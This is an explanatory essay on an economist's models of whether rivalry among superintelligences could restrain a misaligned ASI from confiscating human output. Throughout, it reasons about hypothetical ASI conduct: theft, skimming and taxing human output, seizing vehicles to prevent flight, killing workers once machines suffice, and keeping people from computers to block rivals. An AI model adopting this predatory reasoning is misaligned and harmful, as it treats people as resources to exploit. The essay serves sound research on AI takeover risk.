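# Competition among jurisdictions as a restraint on a misaligned superintelligence

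## What the argument says and where it comes from

An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. Many people who study the risks of AI expect that an ASI with no regard for human welfare would take everything people need to live. The economist Henry A. Thompson disputes this in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper released in November 2025 and revised in June 2026. Economists have long argued that a ruler takes less from subjects who can leave for a rival. Thompson applies this idea to ASIs and concludes that rivalry among them could protect people even if none of the ASIs cares about them. His AI Frontiers author page, *Henry Thompson*, lists him as an assistant professor at the University of Mississippi who studies organized crime and other settings where people cannot rely on government to protect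 their property.

In Thompson's running example, an ASI controls a region where people mine zinc. The ASI wants the metal, and nobody in the region is strong enough to stop it from seizing the whole stock without paying. A second ASI of equal strength controls a neighboring region. If the first ASI takes everything, the miners can move some of their production capacity across the border, and the first ASI then gets less zinc in every later year. It may do better to take little enough that the miners prefer to stay, which Thompson calls skimming. The miners still lose part of their output and get nothing in return, but they stay alive and keep the rest.

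In economic terms, each region is a jurisdiction, a territory in which one power can tax, confiscate and punish. Exit means moving oneself or one's productive capacity out of that power's reach. Interjurisdictional competition is the rivalry among such powers for people, capital or output that can move between their territories.

### Why a misaligned ASI would seek resources

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Misalignment alone does not imply that the system will seek resources such as zinc, but instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect it. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed this idea, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. A system built to prove theorems needs computers and electricity, and one built to make paper clips needs metal. Both need to keep running to reach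 their goals. Thompson therefore assumes an acquisitive ASI, one that seeks resources whatever its final goal.

The pessimistic argument is that people hold land, energy and metals that an ASI could use, and an ASI stronger than every government gains more by taking them than by buying them. In Thompson's notation, the ASI earns $S_a$ when it steals and $E_a$ when it trades, and $S_a$ is larger because the ASI doesn't pay for what it takes. If the two sides interact only once and the theft has no later consequences, the ASI steals. Economists call taking by force without payment predation. Under full predation the ASI takes everything, and people may not survive.

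Thompson accepts all of this and adds one more convergent goal, which he calls economizing. An agent that wastes resources achieves less of its final goal, so even an ASI with an unknown and alien goal will look for the means that use the fewest resources. The dispute is therefore over whether anything would make full predation wasteful for such an ASI. Miller (2023), another economist, also placed humanity's best hope in the possibility that unaligned ASIs would see a practical benefit in preserving people. But in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* he was much less confident that this would protect them, and cautiously guessed that the chance of survival was only ten to forty percent.

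### Wealth that can leave

The economist Albert O. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, traced the idea that mobility restrains rulers to eighteenth-century writers who watched a new kind of property spread across Europe. Unlike land and buildings, money, company stock and merchandise could be moved across borders. Montesquieu saw particular promise in the bill of exchange, a written order to pay a sum of money, often in another country, because it let a trader send wealth abroad without leaving a trace. Sudden confiscations then defeated their own purpose, and rulers had to govern more wisely than they might have wished.

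The Montesquieu scholar Céline Spector stresses that this moderation "comes from no moral intention". The prince is still greedy, and only his calculation has changed. Thompson's ASI is the same sort of ruler, though it differs in strength. Spector also notes that Montesquieu thought commerce could keep a moderate state from sliding into despotism but could not make a despotic state moderate. His example was Russia, where the laws of the state contradicted the operations of exchange on which commerce depended. An ASI that sealed its territory before anyone had moved anything out would be in the same position, and the threat of flight would not restrain it.

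Adam Smith gave two reasons why governments tax capital more lightly than land. A tax collector can measure a field, but the size of a merchant's capital is "almost always a secret". The owner of capital, unlike the owner of land, can also take it elsewhere and end the industry it supported. Only part of this applies to the miners. They could hide little from an ASI able to observe far more than an eighteenth-century tax collector. They can take their skills and machines elsewhere but not the ore, so an ASI that could work the mines by itself would lose nothing when they left.

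### Towns, exit and the revenue-maximizing state

In the twentieth century economists turned these remarks into a theory of government. They began with public goods such as police protection, which people enjoy in common. Each person can hope to avoid tax by understating how much he wants these goods, so no government can tell how much to provide. Charles M. Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) answered that people reveal which local services they want by choosing where to live. For example, a family that wants good schools moves to a town that spends on them, and a family with no use for a beach avoids a town that taxes its residents to pay lifeguards.

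The result depends on seven assumptions:

1. Households move freely to the town that suits them best.
2. They know what every town taxes and provides.
3. They have a large number of towns to choose from.
4. No job ties them to a place; Tiebout supposes that they all live on dividends.
5. No town's services help or harm its neighbors.
6. Each town has an ideal size, because something in it is fixed. In Tiebout's example, a town whose residents' tastes call for 500 yards of beach at a population of 13,000 cannot double in size if the whole beach is 600 yards long.
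7. Towns below their ideal size recruit residents, and towns above it try to shed them.

Tiebout conceded that real people are neither perfectly mobile nor perfectly informed. People register a preference for a town by moving there, so the more difficult or expensive it is to move, the worse the match between people and towns.

Several of these assumptions look weaker still in the zinc case. The miners depend on work that exists only where there is ore. They may have only two or three ASIs to choose from, and they must guess how a mind far beyond their own will treat them. The ASIs can also harm people across their borders by polluting or fighting. A deeper difference is that Tiebout's towns serve their residents. The city manager buys police and parks for them, and loses his job if he lets taxes rise above those of similar towns. Thompson's ASI takes from people and owes them nothing, and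 it stays in power even if its miners leave.

Hirschman had introduced the general terms in his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organization can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and complain in the hope of improving it, which he called voice. Complaint can move a government that needs votes or fears revolt. It cannot move an ASI that gives human welfare no weight and cannot be overthrown, so exit is the only restraint left. But Hirschman's 1978 essay also gives reasons to doubt that exit always restrains a ruler. When emigration alarmed Ireland in the 1950s, its government adopted a plan to develop the economy and give people a reason to stay. East Germany faced a similar outflow and built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Hirschman also cites the anthropologist H. J. Nieboer, who argued that plentiful open land, which lets laborers walk away, can lead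 lords to enslave them. Thompson's model leaves out the possibility that a ruler who fears losing his subjects will force them to stay instead of treating them better.

Tiebout's theory assumed that governments mean well or at least answer to residents. Later writers asked how mobility would affect governments that do neither. According to *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2024), competition among towns drives out local planners who seek excessive political rents (gains for themselves beyond what the job warrants), much as it drives out firms that overcharge. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan went furthest in *The Power to Tax* (1980). They modeled the state as a Leviathan that tries to raise as much revenue as it can, and argued that competition among governments for mobile people and capital can partly replace constitutional limits on taxation. They saw that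 such governments would rather not compete, and they objected to schemes in which a central government raises taxes and shares out the proceeds, because the regions then no longer have to compete for taxpayers.

Thompson clearly builds on their work. Their Leviathan already cares only for revenue, and he replaces it with a ruler that is also too strong to resist. This added strength matters because even a greedy state relies on officials and soldiers who can refuse an order or leave, while an ASI need not depend on anyone in that way.

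### Thompson's four cases

Thompson starts with the mildest situation and removes one protection at a time. At first, a human government can still punish a moderately strong ASI. The threat of punishment is credible only if the cost to people of punishing a theft, $C_h$, is smaller than the cost to them of letting it pass, $H_h$. Suppose a theft would cost the miners 100. If punishing the ASI costs 30, the ASI expects punishment and buys the zinc instead. If punishing it costs 150, people tolerate the theft, just as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much.

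He then supposes that the ASI is too strong for any government to punish, but that equally strong ASIs rule nearby, as in the example of the two regions with miners who can cross between them. Whether the local ASI skims or steals depends on its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of one unit received next period. A patient ASI, with a discount factor near 1, skims because stealing would drive miners away and lose it the zinc they would have produced.

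In the next case, people can no longer restrain an ASI by leaving for a rival's territory. They may be unable to move, one ASI may far surpass the others, or the ASIs may agree, openly or tacitly, not to compete. The only remaining restraint is what the political economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest, a ruler's stake in the total output of its territory. People who lose everything they produce have little reason to work, so a patient ASI taxes them but leaves them enough to keep working.

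In the last case, the ASI also has no future as ruler and gets only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many ASIs each have a weak hold on the same zinc. People can respond by producing only what they need for themselves, since nobody can steal zinc that hasn't been produced. An ASI that wants more must pay for it in advance. Thompson adapts this arrangement from Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits.

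Thompson holds that human welfare worsens with each step. The payoffs he assigns do not fully support this, since people whom a patient ASI pays in advance receive the full value of trade, which they never get from an ASI that skims or taxes. But his main conclusion does not depend on the ranking. He argues that the worst outcome can occur only when there are no credible sanctions, no exit and no patience. If any one of the three protections is strong enough, full confiscation is not an equilibrium, meaning that an ASI pursuing its own interest would not settle on it.

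The three are less independent than this suggests. In Thompson's own model, an impatient ASI with neighboring rivals seizes the whole stock in the first period, and people flee only afterward. Exit without patience is therefore a weak defense, because it limits how long people suffer but does not prevent the first seizure, which the model assumes they survive. All four cases also assume that the ASI wants something people produce. Thompson separately considers an ASI with no use for human output, and suggests that people might pay it to avoid harming them as a side effect of its other work.

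The economist Tyler Cowen had asked for formal models of AI doom. In a November 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*, he welcomed the paper as a contribution to a literature that still has to be built, rather than as the final word.

### Rival superintelligences and rival governments

Thompson's second case is a multipolar world, in which several ASIs exist and none can overpower the rest. The ASIs compete for people, who can move between them. If there is one ASI and many human governments, the ASI can instead be the one that moves, with governments competing for it. It can offer its services to whichever government asks least of it, and threaten to withdraw them from any government that tries to restrain it.

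Competition now works against people, a reversal Hirschman also described for capital. Montesquieu and Smith had praised capital's mobility as a check on arbitrary princes, but by 1978 corporations could move subsidiaries out of a country, banks could refuse to renew its loans, and wealthy citizens could send their money abroad. Capital often left countries that planned to tax the rich or share the gains from growth more evenly, and the threat that it would leave could block such reforms.

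In his first case, Thompson treats the power to punish as if one government held it. If several hold it, a government that punishes the ASI also risks losing the ASI's services to a neighbor, which raises its cost of punishing, $C_h$. That cost may then exceed $H_h$ for each government separately, even when the governments as a group would gain from punishing. An agreement among governments not to compete could therefore make punishment credible again, whereas such an agreement among ASIs would leave people with nowhere better to go.

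Some governments would be more exposed than others. Hirschman expected capital flight to matter least in the largest and most powerful countries, whose investors feel they have nowhere else to go. By the same reasoning, an ASI would have less leverage over a government if it could not replace the chips or power plants in that government's territory with others elsewhere.

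## The formal model of people fleeing to a rival superintelligence

The first two of Thompson's four cases are formal games. In one, people can punish a theft, and in the other they can only leave for a neighboring ASI.

### Punishing a theft

In the first game the ASI either buys a fixed quantity of zinc at the market price or steals it. If it steals, people either do nothing or pay to punish it. To punish it, a government takes the zinc back and then, for example, fines the ASI, caps its electricity and computing power, or cuts its internet connection. The game can end in three ways:

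| What happens | ASI's payoff | People's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The ASI buys the zinc | $E_a$ | $E_h$ |
| The ASI steals and people do nothing | $S_a$ | $-H_h$ |
| The ASI steals and people punish it | $-P_a$ | $-C_h$ |

The subscript $a$ marks the ASI's payoffs, and $h$ marks humans' payoffs. Thompson assumes that $S_a > E_a > -P_a$, so the ASI likes an unpunished theft best and a punished one least.

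Thompson solves the game by backward induction, working out the last move first. People carry out the punishment only if $C_h$ is smaller than $H_h$. The ASI can make the same comparison in advance, so if the threat is credible, it buys the zinc and people never have to punish it. This reasoning doesn't depend on the ASI's final goal or on the good being zinc. He applies the same logic to chips, labor and political power, and to fraud and blackmail as well as force.

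Because the quantity is fixed, the ASI in this game cannot choose a smaller theft. If it could, it would keep each theft just below the cost of punishing it. Suppose punishment costs people 30. They would punish a theft of 100 but not a theft of 29, so the ASI could take 29 without paying and buy the rest. The amount people lose therefore depends on how much their best reply to a theft, whether punishing the ASI or leaving, would cost them.

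### Flight instead of punishment

In the second game, punishment no longer works. Two equally strong ASIs can each take whatever they like from people in their own area, but nothing from each other.

The game now repeats without end. In each period the ASI trades, steals or skims. People see what it has done and then stay, resist or flee. Fleeing means moving part of their mining capacity to the neighbor's area. From highest to lowest, the ASI's payoffs per period are:

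- $S_a$ when it steals
- $T_a$ when it skims
- $s_a$ in each period after people have fled
- $E_a$ when it trades

People do best when the ASI trades. They lose $h_h$ per period when it skims, and more, $f_h$, when they live under the rival. Resisting a skim is worse still, because they lose $h_h$ from the skim and $C_h$ from a punishment that achieves nothing. Their worst outcome is to stay with an ASI that steals, where they lose $H_h$.

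Given this ranking, people never resist, because resistance recovers nothing. The ASI never trades, because even what it collects after people have fled is worth more to it than trade. The ASI therefore chooses between stealing and skimming, and people choose between staying and fleeing.

Thompson assumes that people follow a rule known in game theory as grim trigger, under which they leave forever after a single theft. The threat deters the ASI only if people would carry it out. They can't undo the loss of $H_h$ in the period of the theft. In every later period, they lose $H_h$ if they stay and $f_h$ if they leave. They therefore leave whenever $f_h$ is smaller than $H_h$, however patient they are. Their patience would matter if they had to make a large upfront payment to move, but the model doesn't include one.

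### How patient the ASI must be

An ASI that always skims collects $T_a$ in every period. With a discount factor of $\delta_a$, that stream is worth $T_a + \delta_a T_a + \delta_a^2 T_a + \dots$ today, which adds up to

$$\frac{T_a}{1-\delta_a}.$$

An ASI that steals collects $S_a$ once and $s_a$ in every later period, which is worth

$$S_a + \frac{\delta_a s_a}{1-\delta_a}.$$

The ASI skims if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by $1-\delta_a$ and rearranging gives

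$$\delta_a \ge \frac{S_a - T_a}{S_a - s_a}.$$

The numerator is what the ASI gains today by stealing instead of skimming, and the denominator is how much its annual income falls after the year of the theft.

Thompson gives no figures, so suppose that stealing brings the ASI 100 and skimming brings it 40 a year. If most miners can leave, and the ASI collects only 10 a year afterward, the threshold is (100 − 40)/(100 − 10), or 0.67. If few can leave and it still collects 35, the threshold rises to (100 − 40)/(100 − 35), or 0.92.

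For an ASI with a discount factor of 0.9, skimming is worth 400 in either region. Stealing is worth 190 where most miners can leave, so the ASI would skim there. Where few can leave, stealing is worth 415, so it would take everything. How patient a real ASI would be depends partly on how long it expects to stay in control.

How quickly people can leave matters as well as how many can. Wildasin (2001) found in *Fiscal Competition in Space and Time* that when resources can move only slowly and at a cost, a government's best tax on them is lower the faster they can adjust. Thompson's miners are gone one period after the theft, but suppose they need several years to leave and the ASI can keep taking 100 a year until they do. In the region that most miners can leave, a three-year escape raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.87. A five-year escape raises it to 0.92, about as high as in the region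 that few can leave.

### How much the ASI skims

If the ASI skims 80 instead of 40 in the region that most people can leave, the threshold drops to 20/90, or 0.22, and even a very impatient ASI refrains from taking everything.

| Case | Skimmed each year | Collected each year after flight | Lowest discount factor for restraint | Left to people out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most can leave, lighter skimming | 40 | 10 | 0.67 | 60 |
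| Few can leave, lighter skimming | 40 | 35 | 0.92 | 60 |
| Most can leave, heavy skimming | 80 | 10 | 0.22 | 20 |

Restraint is therefore easiest to secure when it benefits people least. The condition distinguishes skimming from full predation, but an ASI can meet it and still leave people poor.

People stay only while $h_h$ is smaller than $f_h$, so what they would lose by leaving limits how much the ASI can skim. Assume for simplicity that people lose one unit for every unit the ASI takes. If the rival would take 30 units a year and moving would cause a loss equivalent to another 10 a year, the local ASI can skim up to 40. If the rival would take 60 and the loss from moving is 20, the local ASI can skim up to 80. An ASI that gives human welfare no weight has no reason to take less than the limit.

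Difficulty leaving can therefore raise or lower the threshold $s_a$. When moving is expensive, the ASI can skim more, which lowers the threshold and makes total confiscation less likely but leaves people poorer. When few people can move at all, the threshold rises and total confiscation becomes more likely.

The payoff ranking also excludes trade by assumption. For it to hold with the figures above, trade would have to bring the ASI less than 10 a year. If everyone could flee, $s_a$ would be zero, and the ranking would hold only if the ASI lost money whenever it bought zinc, which is hard to believe if it wants the metal. If trade brought it 8, and people could leave so easily that it could skim only 5, it would do better to buy. Thompson's model is more pessimistic than necessary on this point, because strong enough competition could lead the ASI to trade instead of steal. In the last of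 his four cases, he does rank trade above theft from people who produce only for themselves.

### Why a rival would take less

Fleeing helps people only if the rival treats them better than a thief would, and Thompson assumes that it does. In a footnote, he suggests that the rival may need little zinc, be kinder to people, or be relatively better at stealing than at other work. None of these reasons involves competition. A rival with little use for zinc has little reason to attract miners, and a benevolent rival isn't misaligned in Thompson's sense.

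He also writes of a "market for theft" in which ASIs compete by offering to take less. But in the model, only the local ASI makes choices, and the rival's behavior is a fixed number, $f_h$. If the rival were an exact copy of an ASI that steals everything, $f_h$ would equal $H_h$. People would then gain nothing by leaving, so the possibility of their leaving would not restrain the local ASI.

*Divided We Stand, United We Fall* (Karayalcin, 2005) uses a model built to explain the economic rise of Europe to show that competition can lead rulers to take a smaller share of what their subjects produce. Each ruler in the model is selfish. He spends part of his share on services that make his subjects more productive, such as security, courts and irrigation, and consumes the rest. Subjects can move to another ruler if they pay a one-time cost.

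Karayalcin compares two extremes. In an empire, the cost of moving is infinite. With the model's standard numbers, the emperor taxes away 38 percent of output and keeps 12 percent of that revenue for himself, or about 5 percent of output. In a system of states, moving costs nothing, all the rulers set their terms at once, and subjects go wherever they will be best off. A ruler who keeps anything for himself loses subjects to one who keeps less, so in equilibrium the rulers keep nothing. With the same numbers, the tax is one-third of output, and all of it is spent on services.

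The model supplies the step missing from Thompson's argument, but it needs some adapting. Karayalcin's rulers want subjects even when they keep nothing from them, because a country needs a minimum population to support an army and survive. An ASI that wanted people only for their zinc would stop competing for them before the share it kept fell to zero. The model also leaves open what happens when moving is possible but expensive, which is the most likely situation for the miners.

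### When undercutting pays

A small example, from neither paper, shows how much the cost of moving matters. Two ASIs rule equal populations, and each takes 40 per person every year, the most that people will bear. To attract the other's people, an ASI must cut its take by more than the cost of moving.

Suppose moving costs the equivalent of 25 a year. To attract its rival's people, the ASI must then cut its take to just under 15. It would rule twice as many people but collect just under 30, less than the 40 it collected before, so both ASIs go on taking 40. If moving costs 10, the ASI can attract them with a take of just under 30 and collect almost 60. Undercutting increases what the ASI collects only if moving costs less than 20, half of the original take.

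People with a moving cost of 25 are free to leave, but a second ASI does not reduce what is taken from them. With a moving cost of 10, the ASIs compete but never reach a stable take. They can profitably undercut each other until both take 20 per person. A further cut to 10 would double an ASI's population but halve its take per person, so it would gain nothing. But each ASI could now raise its take by almost 10 without losing anyone, so the takes would rise again and the undercutting would resume.

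More rivals would make undercutting more attractive. If five equal ASIs each took 40 and moving cost 25, one that cut its take to 15 could win all five populations and collect 75 instead of 40. A small ASI also has more to gain from undercutting than a large one. If one of two ASIs rules 25 people and the other rules 75, the smaller could raise its income from 1,000 to almost 1,500 by cutting its take per person from 40 to 15. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) describes a similar pattern among firms, called the "fat-cat" effect. Firms with many established customers set high prices to profit from them, so a newcomer can enter with lower prices.

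Competition works even better if an ASI can offer newcomers separate terms, as it surely could. It can then bid for more people without taking less from its existing population, and whatever it takes from newcomers is extra income. Each ASI would therefore keep improving its offer to the other's people. In the example with a moving cost of 25, both would end up offering to take almost nothing from newcomers, so neither could take more than about 25 from its own people without losing them. The take would fall from 40 to about 25 without anyone having to move.

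All these calculations assume that the rival ASIs respond to a competitor's lower take by cutting their own, rather than by going to war or agreeing not to compete for each other's people. They also assume that people know what each ASI takes and believe that an offer will last.

### Finding out what a rival takes

Difficulty comparing rivals can damage competition as much as difficulty moving between them. In 1971 the economist Peter Diamond studied a market where many firms sell the same product and customers must spend a little time or money to learn each price. As Whitmeyer (2020) explains, even an arbitrarily small search cost leads all firms to behave like monopolists, a result now called the Diamond paradox.

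*Consumer Search* (Ellison, 2022) gives the proof. Suppose the cheapest firm charges less than a monopolist would. It can raise its price by slightly less than the cost to a customer of checking another firm, keep the customers who have come to it, and earn more. The same reasoning applies at every price below the monopoly price. Once all firms charge the monopoly price, no firm gains by cutting it, because no customers are searching for a lower one.

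If miners had to send a scout across the border to learn how another ASI treats people, both ASIs might go on taking 40 even if moving cost nothing. The result is less severe when some people can compare terms for free. In a model by the economist Dale Stahl that Ellison also presents, prices fall toward cost as the share of such people approaches 100 percent. Adding firms raises prices, because one firm among many has little chance of being the cheapest and does better to charge a high price to customers who don't compare. Reliable news about three ASIs might therefore protect miners better than having thirty ASIs to choose from.

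An ASI that wanted more miners would have a reason to publish its terms, which firms in Diamond's model cannot do. But Ellison describes another model, by the economist Chris Wilson, in which a firm gains by making its own price harder to discover. More customers then visit its competitor first, so the competitor raises its price, which lets the first firm raise its price too. By the same logic, ASIs could keep people poorly informed without agreeing to do so.

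### What binds the rival after people arrive

Even a well-known offer is worth little if the rival ASI can withdraw it. In Thompson's model, people lose $f_h$ in every period after they flee, as though the rival's terms were permanently fixed, but nothing in the model makes the rival keep to them.

Economists who study switching costs have worked on the same problem. Once a customer has bought a printer, for example, the maker can charge a high price for ink. Firms that cannot commit to future prices offer new customers a good deal, then overcharge them once leaving has become expensive, a pattern Klemperer calls "bargain-then-ripoff". In the simplest models, the early bargain exactly makes up for the later overcharging, but Klemperer writes that customers usually do worse. In most models, switching costs raise profits and reduce social welfare, and the limited laboratory evidence also points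 to higher profits.

Governments can behave in the same way. *The Role of Mobility in Tax and Subsidy Competition* (Haupt and Krieger, 2009) models two governments that compete for firms. The governments first offer subsidies, and the firms choose where to settle. Then the governments set taxes, and the firms decide whether to stay or move. By then most firms have formed local ties that make leaving costly, so the governments can tax them more heavily than they otherwise could.

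Haupt and Krieger found, counterintuitively, that under fairly weak conditions governments end up with more money when it becomes easier for firms to move a second time. Taxes fall, but subsidies fall by more, because a government will pay less to attract a firm it may not keep. If ASIs competed by paying people to come, making it easier to leave again could likewise make people worse off overall.

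Miners could rely on advance payments less than firms can. A firm can pass a subsidy on to shareholders in another country before taxes rise. An ASI strong enough to seize all the zinc in its territory could also take back whatever it gave the miners on arrival. The payment would protect them only if they could keep it out of the ASI's reach, perhaps with relatives in a third region.

Distrust can also remove the rival's reason to make an offer. In the example of two equal ASIs that each take 40 from everyone, suppose moving costs 100 once rather than a certain sum every year. If people trust the rival to keep its terms for ten years, the move costs them 10 a year, ignoring discounting, and undercutting is profitable. If they trust it for only four years, the move costs 25 a year and undercutting is not profitable. A rival that cannot make a believable long-term promise may therefore not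 compete, and the local ASI can keep taking 40.

The possibility that people will leave again could restrain the rival too, but only if there is a third ASI or people are willing to return to the first. If there are only two ASIs and people never return to one that has stolen from them, those who have fled the first have no alternative to the second, which then rules them without competition.

The original threat is weaker if people go back. With the earlier figures, an ASI that steals gains 60 at once and loses 30 for each year that people stay away. If they return after two years, the threat deters no ASI with a discount factor below 1, because the present value of the loss is less than 60. If they stay away for three years, it deters an ASI whose discount factor is at least 0.81. Two rivals can therefore restrain each other without a third, but they must be more patient than Thompson's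 formula requires.

An ASI could also make leaving harder from the start. Klemperer notes that Gillette repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other makers' blades would not fit. An ASI could supply mining machines that run only on its own power grid, or pay for services in a currency that nobody accepts elsewhere. Thompson's ASI cannot do this, because it can only trade, steal or skim.

### The first theft

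People in Thompson's game flee only after the theft, so they can escape only if the theft leaves them able to travel. An ASI that expected them to flee could take their vehicles and fuel along with the zinc. If this kept most of them in place and the ASI collected 35 a year instead of 10, the threshold would rise from 0.67 to 0.92. The danger is greatest for people who wait for proof of bad intentions before they prepare to leave.

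A theft that killed everyone would prevent flight, but it would also end the mining, so the ASI would collect nothing afterward and the threshold would be 60/100, or 0.6. As long as the ASI depends on the miners, it has more reason to avoid killing them than to avoid robbing them. This reverses if it can run the mines with its own machines. If it could produce 50 a year without people, which is more than the 40 it gets by skimming, the threshold would be 60/50, or 1.2, and no amount of patience would protect the miners.

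In that calculation the ASI's income falls because people have died, and the presence of a rival makes no difference. Thompson derives the same condition for an ASI whose people have nowhere to go. In that case, $s_a$ is what the ASI collects once people who have lost everything no longer see much point in producing. If flight and discouragement reduce the ASI's income by the same amount, an ASI with a rival needs to be as patient as one without. A rival improves people's position only if it makes the local ASI lose more income, limits how much that ASI can skim, or gives people a tolerable place to live after a theft.

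## Models of a ruler with no rival: patience and payment in advance

When people cannot leave, an ASI's only reason for restraint is its interest in what they will produce next. Olson (1993) explained this kind of restraint in human rulers in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. He got the idea while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but used his army against bandits. Most people there apparently preferred Feng to White Wolf, a bandit leader who robbed people and moved on.

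Olson calls a ruler like Feng a stationary bandit. A roving bandit takes all he can, and people who expect to lose everything produce little. A stationary bandit robs the same people every year, so he leaves them part of their output to give them a reason to produce more, and he stops others from robbing them.

### The tax that raises the most revenue

If people produce 100 units when nobody taxes them and 100(1 − *t*) when the ruler takes a share *t* of their output, the ruler's revenue is 100*t*(1 − *t*).

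| Tax rate | Output | Ruler's revenue | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 40% | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |

Revenue is highest at a tax rate of 50 percent, where the ruler and the people get 25 units each. Cutting the rate to 40 percent would give the people 11 more units and the ruler 1 fewer, so a ruler who gives the people's welfare no weight would not do it. At 50 percent he receives half of any extra output, so he pays for a road only if it adds at least twice its cost to output.

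How much people keep depends on how much the tax reduces their production. Robinson (2001), in *When is a State Predatory?*, notes that in Olson and Martin McGuire's 1996 formal model, the ruler takes everything if taxes do not reduce production. Even a moderate reduction may protect people poorly. If output fell only to 100(1 − *t*/2), revenue would keep rising until the tax rate reached 100 percent, with people producing 50 and keeping nothing. The ruler would then have to leave them only enough to keep working.

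### What a rival changes

A ruler can also seize everything at once. Under Thompson's condition, an ASI whose people are trapped will hold back only if its discount factor is at least $(S_a - T_a)/(S_a - s_a)$, where $T_a$ is now the yearly tax. The condition has the same form as in the game of flight, so a rival matters only through its effect on $T_a$ and $s_a$.

In the economy above, people who cannot leave expect a tax of 50 percent and produce 50. The ASI can collect 25 every year, or it can take all 50 once and perhaps 5 a year afterward. It chooses the yearly tax if its discount factor is at least 25/45, or about 0.56.

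Now suppose a rival's offer forces the local ASI to cut its tax to 20 percent. People produce 80 and keep 64, more than twice as much as before. The ASI now collects only 16 a year but could seize 80. Even if everyone would flee after a theft, the threshold is 64/80, or 0.80. In this example the rival makes people richer as long as the ASI is patient, but it also makes seizure more tempting.

Savings make seizure more tempting. Olson observes that an autocrat who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it. If the trapped people also own machines and stores worth 50 to the ASI, it can seize 100 instead of 50, and the threshold rises from 0.56 to 0.79.

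Thompson suggests that an ASI might limit its own power, for example with a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, to persuade people to produce more. In the table's illustration, people who fear an 80 percent tax produce 20, and the ASI collects 16. If they trust a 50 percent cap, they produce 50 and it collects 25. But Olson argues that people can never fully believe an autocrat's promise, because no court or other power in his territory can hold him to it. An ASI too strong for anyone to punish would have the same problem.

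### Whether an ASI would be patient

Thompson expects an ASI to be patient enough to levy taxes. Unlike a human ruler, a digital ASI has no natural lifespan and can keep backup copies. Almost all of its existence lies in the future, so he reasons that it will value future income much more than a person would.

Olson's reading of history gives this some support. He writes that subjects had good reason to wish their king a long life, and that a king who cared about his heirs had a reason to look beyond his own death. The formal support is weaker. Skaperdas (2011) points out in *Proprietary Public Finance* that McGuire and Olson's model is static, so it contains no formal argument about how far ahead a ruler looks.

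A long life also removes only one reason to prefer income now. Another is that an ASI can use resources to get more resources. Suppose it builds machines from stolen zinc, and its resources double every period. A unit that arrives next period is then worth only half a unit today, so the ASI's effective discount factor is 0.5, even if it expects to exist forever and doesn't mind when it reaches its goal.

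That is below the threshold of 0.67 in the earlier example, where stealing brought the ASI 100 at once and 10 a year afterward, and skimming brought 40 a year. Stealing is worth 110 to the fast-growing ASI and skimming only 80. With these payoffs, an ASI that grows by more than 50 percent per period would steal.

Growth in people's output would have the opposite effect. If their output rose by half each period while the ASI's own resources doubled, the effective discount factor would be 1.5/2, or 0.75, and the ASI would skim.

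The ASI's expansion may also be short. Suppose the doubling stops after a known number of periods, people's output stays constant, and the ASI has a discount factor of 0.99 from then on. It skims if it expects six doublings or fewer and steals if it expects more. Immortality therefore protects people only if the ASI does not have too much fast growth ahead of it. An ASI that has just gained power over people may well have most of its growth still to come.

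An ASI will also discount income that it may lose the power to collect. If a rival has a one-in-three chance of capturing the ASI's territory each period, the ASI's effective discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.63, again below the threshold. Thompson rules out this danger by assuming that ASIs cannot take anything from one another.

Konrad and Skaperdas (2006), in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*, argue that for most of history rulers competed by fighting over land and the serfs tied to it, and seldom tried to attract people with lower taxes. This kind of rivalry makes each ruler less patient, and both skimming and taxing depend on patience.

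Joe Carlsmith, Elliott Thornley and others have suggested that AIs with short-term goals would be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that designing AIs this way could backfire, because a powerful AI with a short horizon has no reason to leave people anything for later. In the zinc example, an ASI that cares about only one period compares 100 with 40 and takes the 100.

The two arguments concern different stages. A short horizon may keep an AI from working toward power that would benefit it only years later. Thompson's warning applies if the AI gets that power anyway, perhaps because people hand it over. A developer would have to judge which danger is greater.

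### When patience makes a ruler worse

Robinson argues that a patient ruler with a large stake in the economy will not necessarily look after it. In his model, an elite decides each period how much to invest in public goods such as roads, which raise output but also help people outside the elite to organize and take power. A larger share of output gives the elite more to gain from roads, but also more to lose if it loses power. A more patient elite gives more weight to that future loss, so it may invest less.

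Robinson supports the model with dictators who owned much of their countries and ruined them anyway. Rafael Trujillo controlled about 85 percent of the Dominican economy but avoided building roads to rural villages. In Zaire, only 6,000 of the 90,000 miles of road that existed at independence remained usable under Mobutu, who thought better infrastructure would help people organize against him. These cases are not conclusive, because a long reign doesn't prove that the ruler expected one. Robinson acknowledges this but argues that the Duvaliers in Haiti and the Somozas in Nicaragua felt secure for many years.

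An ASI that nobody can overthrow need not worry that roads would help people rebel, but it might worry about computers, because people with enough of them could build a second ASI. It would then have a reason to keep people away from advanced equipment and knowledge, even if this reduced their output of zinc. The more it valued its future, the stronger this reason would be.

### Trading with stronger caravans

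A stationary bandit limits what he takes because he will collect again next year. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) describes a defense that can work without repeated dealings. The evidence comes from reports by about 20 Europeans who traveled in west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century.

Caravans of middlemen, typically of 70 or 80 people, came to villages in the interior for ivory, rubber and beeswax. The middlemen controlled the supply of guns and could retreat to the coast after a raid. The villagers rarely traveled far from home and could not run away. If they refused to deal with a violent caravan, it could still come back and take what it wanted.

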